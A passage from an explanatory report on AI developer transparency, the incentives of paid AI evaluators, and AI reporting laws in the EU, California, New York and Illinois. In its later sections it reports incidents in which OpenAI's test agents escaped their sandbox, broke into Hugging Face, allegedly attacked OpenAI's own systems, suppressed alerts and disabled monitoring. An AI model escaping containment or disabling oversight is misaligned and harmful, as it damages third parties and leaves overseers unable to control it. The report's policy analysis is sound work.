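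Responsible Care later added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's reply to the research mentions a new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance. He adds that a US government report credited his work with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care.

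The safety frameworks that developers promised at Seoul have the same weakness as the original Responsible Care codes, since each company sets its own limits and no common body punishes failure. AI commitments may attract different kinds of companies, however. Responsible Care attracted relatively heavy polluters, whereas the first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored better than later ones. But those scores measured published documents. AI has no public record of harm comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used, so nobody can yet repeat their test on AI developers.

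### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Third-party checks can fail too. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

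In an experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants under the old system reported paying.
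- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The old price was lower than that, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

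The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept the old system, to check how honest its audits were. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting a pollution limit, often by a small margin. Under the new system this share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

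The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants directly and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants had improved most. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

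The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. AI audits differ from pollution audits in at least two ways. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days using standard equipment, while competent AI evaluators may disagree about which test to run. And AI developers mostly don't face a regulator that can shut them down based on an evaluator's report.

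### What a harsh report costs an AI evaluator

The incentive to soften a finding can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose softening it raises the chance of keeping a client by *r*, and that client's future work is worth *V*. The chance that somebody exposes the evaluator is *d*, and exposure would cost *L*. Softening pays if

*rV* > *dL*

If *r* is 30% and *V* is $2 million, the expected gain from softening is $600,000. If *d*, the chance of exposure, is 5% and *L* is $4 million, the expected loss is $200,000, so softening is profitable. Raising *d* to 20% increases the expected loss to $800,000, which makes softening unprofitable. In Gujarat, random assignment reduced *r*, the repeated readings raised *d*, and better pay gave auditors more to lose.

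Developers usually choose their own AI evaluators, but the evaluators have different sources of money.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it could lose by a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access to unreleased models and free use of models |
| A firm the developer pays | Fees from the developer | The next contract, as well as access |
| A consultancy with other business with the developer | Fees from many clients | The other business too |
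| Vals AI, which tests and ranks models | Investors | Depends on who buys its services |

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But developers provide large amounts of free computing for its tests and research, and METR has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, NPR reports.

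METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers four companies, shows what is at stake. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, and money alone can't buy that access. A list of METR's risk assessments up to September 2026 has 22 entries, 19 of which METR carried out in partnership with the companies. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, so METR can work without a developer's cooperation but rarely does.

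People who give money to METR are probably worried about dangerous AI, and may lose interest if METR keeps finding that the danger is small. This pressure opposes the pressure from developers, but the two don't necessarily cancel out.

An evaluator paid by the developer is in a position closer to that of Gujarat's auditors under the old system. Its staff may still be honest, and a reputation for honesty can be valuable, but Dranove and Jin describe research in which car inspectors known for easy passes attracted more customers. They also cite research showing that when a seller can shop around for ratings, the published ratings will be biased even if every rater is unbiased, because the seller publishes the most flattering one. An AI developer can do the same by hiring three evaluators and mentioning only the most favorable evaluation in its system card.

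An evaluator's other business with a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership in which Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic. According to NPR, Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also earned millions from consulting for Enron. After Enron's collapse, US regulators barred accounting firms from doing both for the same client. AI evaluators face no comparable rule, though there is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding.

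Vals AI's investors don't need a developer to approve of its results, but they expect a return, so the company has to sell something. It has good reason to be accurate if businesses choosing between models pay for its tests. If developers pay for the tests, or for advice on improving their scores, it has much the same conflict of interest as any other firm they hire.

Developers can also weaken an evaluation through terms other than payment, such as the time allowed for testing. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release and got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A well-funded evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the developer can then find another evaluator or release the model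 without a test.

### Changing who pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would rotate and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

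A pooled fund would stop one company from punishing its evaluator, but the companies could still pressure evaluators together. They all benefit if evaluators ask easy questions, and they could reduce their contributions if the questions become too hard. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund. Independent management would help, but only a binding duty to contribute would remove the threat that companies might leave.

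Random assignment would also stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. It suited Gujarat, where 42 auditing firms took part in the first year and all measured the same pollutants. Far fewer organizations can judge whether a leading AI model might sabotage its developer, and a biosecurity group can't just take over that work. Evaluators also learn a company's systems over time, and random assignment or frequent rotation would waste some of that knowledge. As a compromise, a fund could choose among qualified evaluators for each subject and send a second evaluator to recheck a random sample of the findings.

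Accreditation, in which a recognized body certifies that an evaluator is competent and independent, would help readers exclude amateurs. Koivula and Tlaie want clear standards first. This is sensible because nobody can certify that an evaluator applies a good method until experts agree on what one is. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and still reported false passes in 29% of the readings. The state also limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, so relying on rotation alone would be risky too.

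Insurance could give developers a financial reason to want a strict evaluation. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer that has to pay for explosions wants inspectors to find defects, and insurers could likewise offer AI developers lower premiums for passing a credible evaluation. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are none on record for an AI catastrophe, which could also cost more than any insurer could pay. Koivula and Tlaie concede that such systemic risks make insurance difficult and say strong liability laws would be necessary. Insurance may therefore work better for ordinary harms, such as leaked customer data.

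Evaluators already use an easier remedy: they disclose their conflicts of interest. This is better than hiding them, but Dranove and Jin cite an argument that disclosure can backfire. Readers may not discount biased advice enough, and an adviser who has disclosed a bias may feel free to exaggerate.

Some economists defend having sellers pay for certification. If buyers pay, a product may lack a certificate simply because nobody paid for one. If sellers pay, buyers can treat a missing certificate as bad news, and that inference drives unraveling. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certifiers also earn more by selling to sellers, so the market will choose the more transparent arrangement without regulation. Buyers benefit only if the certificates are honest, and Gujarat's often weren't. The argument supports letting developers pay for audits more strongly than it supports letting them choose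 the auditor.

### Do customers and investors reward disclosure?

Unraveling also requires buyers who will pay more for better quality. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored far higher on average in the 2025 transparency index, but the index doesn't measure whether disclosure won them sales.

In other markets, a credible outside rating can help a company. Dranove and Jin mention the common belief that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the US market in the 1970s. Car buyers cared about reliability because they would have to pay for repairs. A business buying an AI model has similar reasons to ask about accuracy, outages and data protection.

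A customer has good reason to ask whether a model is reliable, but much less reason to ask whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. A bank that uses a model to summarize contracts gets the same summaries either way, and most of the victims of an attack would have no connection to the bank. Market pressure may therefore produce good disclosure about reliability and very little about catastrophic risk. Customers might worry about being associated with a disaster, but that is a weaker incentive than price and performance.

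Large investors can often get information privately before they invest, so they don't need a developer to publish it. Once they own a stake, bad news may reduce its value. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however much damage a model does to other people, so even a well-informed investor may accept a risk that the public wouldn't.

Investors who care about safety may reward the wrong evidence. King and Lenox noted that some socially responsible fund managers favored companies that adopted industry standards like Responsible Care, but membership was little evidence of whether a company was reducing pollution faster. An investor who credits a developer for signing a safety pledge could make the same mistake.

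## What changes when reporting becomes a legal duty?

By late 2026, the EU and California had turned several voluntary practices into legal duties for the largest AI developers. Similar duties take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The laws set deadlines, specify what disclosures must contain and add fines, but none requires a developer to hire an outside auditor until 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. The European Commission has demanded information from developers and California has sued OpenAI, but neither action had led to a decision as of the latest news reports, in October and November.

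### What the laws added

Developers used to publish system cards whenever they chose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but the law now defines the term by training compute. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the company already has a better one. Google could perhaps still defend its late card for the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, because releasing a model mainly so that outsiders can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment under the law.

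The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul have also become compulsory in California, where a large developer must publish one, follow it and explain any significant change within 30 days. Several Seoul signatories ignored their promise, but failing to publish a required document is now a violation under the law's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025).

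SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The voluntary schemes had no penalty for false statements. The attorney general enforces the law, which also protects whistleblowers, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

Those protections cover only certain safety staff who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. They don't mention outside evaluators, so an employee fired for what he told METR, as Tomek Korbak says he was, would probably have to rely on another law.

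### Four laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Main targets | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
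| Public | Summary of training content | Safety framework; report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus audit results |
| Regulator only | Technical documentation; serious incidents | Incidents, within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | As in New York |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself | Attorney general; no required auditor | A new state office; no required auditor | Attorney general and a yearly outside auditor |
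| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU requires developers to disclose little to the public. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that developers must document their models for authorities and for companies that build on them. The only report every developer must publish is a summary of training content. A developer could therefore meet all the regulator's requirements and leave readers of its system card no better informed.

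The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta didn't sign the Code. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance another way.

The fines also differ enormously. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could owe the EU €600 million. In California, a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, though a court could find several violations. The embarrassment of losing in court would probably deter a large developer more than California's fine.

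Illinois went further than California or New York on audits. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Developers will therefore choose their own auditors, as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and they still write the frameworks they are audited against. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, which should at least make a weak audit easier to notice.

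Two California bills from 2025 addressed the quality of auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrollment would have helped readers find out who an auditor was, but it doesn't alone show that an auditor is competent. Neither bill became law that year.

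### When a company's own words become enforceable

The first public dispute over SB 53 began a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place and had therefore broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

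OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and had clarified it in the model's safety report. Based on tests and expert judgment, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

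The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whichever reading is right, companies that write their own enforceable rules have a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to "delay release until an outside team fails to break the safeguards in 200 hours", and another promises to "apply appropriate safeguards". If the first releases after only 150 hours of testing, a prosecutor can easily prove that it broke its promise, but would struggle to prove anything against the second. Stelling and colleagues had already found the frameworks too vague in 2025, before anyone could be fined for breaking them.

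Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's minimum requirements were low. As he described it, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The company can also change the plan as needed.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July exposed a larger gap in the law. Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even when an incident is reportable, the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public.

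OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

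This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an attack on OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI isn't a third party. California now alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems too. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. But an agent that takes over its developer's monitoring system is arguably a more serious warning than one that steals a third party's files, so a good reporting rule would cover both.

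OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. One expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. That is possible, but SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small start-up would be exempt from them unless California also lowered the threshold.

### The Commission's questions

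The EU's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. However, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the figure of more than 30 for both sets combined.

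These requests are harder to ignore than a questionnaire from a university. Each must include a deadline and a warning that the company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organizations during tests.

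As of October 11, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the Commission had announced no finding or penalty. It hasn't published the replies, so the public hasn't learned much from them yet.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements by any business, so the state doesn't have to show that the statements concerned a catastrophe.

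The state's main allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while it was ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It argues that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

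According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether 80 is a lot. A company that monitors its agents carefully will record more incidents than one that barely monitors them.

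The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had found. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe.

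Both accounts of the investigation could be accurate, because a company can give several briefings and still withhold the full list of incidents. Pusateri's first point is less convincing. If every developer has trouble controlling its agents, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but that doesn't show it described its own testing truthfully.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total only $400,000. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer who was misled, but the changes to OpenAI's practices and the profits it would have to give up probably matter more.

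The suit might also produce better information than any voluntary report. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could yield a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. As of November 17, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

### Have legal duties improved the reports?

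None of the scorecards described earlier can show what a legal duty changes. The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and companies that had signed the EU's Code scored higher in it mostly because of IBM. Davies and Bearman looked at disclosures in 2026 but didn't score earlier ones by the same criteria.

A useful study would compare companies that SB 53 covers with companies it doesn't, before and after the law took effect. Suppose the covered companies' average score on the items the law requires rose from 50 to 70, while smaller companies' average rose from 50 to 62. The law could then explain about 8 points of the 20-point rise, and the other 12 would probably have happened anyway. But with only a handful of companies above the revenue threshold, one careless report could change the result.

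EU law has required developers to publish a summary of training content since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone who didn't. If Mondaq's account of the Commission's requests is right, more than 30 companies still hadn't published one when that year ended. Some may have had an excuse, because models already on the market in August 2025 have two extra years to comply. But the number suggests that many companies won't disclose if nobody is enforcing the law.

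### Did voluntary schemes lead to law or delay it?

Legislators borrowed from voluntary practice. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties that the California, New York and EU rules generally share, including model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. Several developers were already doing most of these things, so legislators could require them knowing they were feasible. Illinois then modeled much of its law on those of California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

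Companies that already publish reports have a reason to support a law that makes their competitors do the same. A California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 version of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

Legislators also copied the weaknesses of the voluntary schemes. SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Seoul commitments did. A stricter law may have been impossible to pass, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and he signed SB 53 only after its author softened it in response to industry pressure.

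The claim that voluntary schemes delayed the law is harder to establish. The timing fits, because SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments, and Congress has still passed nothing comparable. When the White House acted again in September 2026, it chose another voluntary accord. A politician who can point to signed promises may feel less need to legislate. But Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Industry lobbying and disagreement about which models to regulate might have caused the same delay without any voluntary promises.

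Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless governments step in. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary schemes, but it doesn't show that those schemes kept governments from stepping in.

### Could the legal minimum become the maximum?

A law might also lead companies to disclose less than they would without it. Suppose a developer's lawyer reviews a draft system card with ten findings, six of which the law requires. A cautious lawyer will cut the other four, because publishing them doesn't help the company comply with the law and each could become evidence in a lawsuit.

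California's complaint makes this worry more realistic. To show that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, Bonta cited the company's October announcement that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that had never looked for these problems would have given him less evidence. The state wasn't necessarily wrong to use it, but judges and prosecutors could reduce the harm by treating prompt, voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency.

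So far, the largest developers disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic chose to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, and OpenAI chose to invite four assessors in. But both decisions followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, and companies may volunteer less once public attention fades. Even a modest legal minimum would be an improvement for companies that disclose almost nothing.

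### What Congress is considering

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which representatives of both parties introduced on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including model cards, risk management plans, incident reports and independent audits.

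These audits would differ from those in Illinois. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the auditor would have to judge whether a company's precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A company therefore couldn't pass just by following its own weak plan. OpenAI supports compulsory audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

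The government would license competing organizations to carry out the audits and could revoke the license of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, says competition would lead auditors to keep improving their methods. But if developers choose their own auditors, competition could also reward lenient ones. The threat of losing a license would deter leniency only if the government rechecked some of the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early.

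The bill is part of a larger package that could override state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package's original draft would block state rules on how companies build AI models, and that the ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

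In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December. If Congress overrode the Illinois law in 2027 and then took two years to license auditors, compulsory audits would not begin until 2029, a year later than under the Illinois law.
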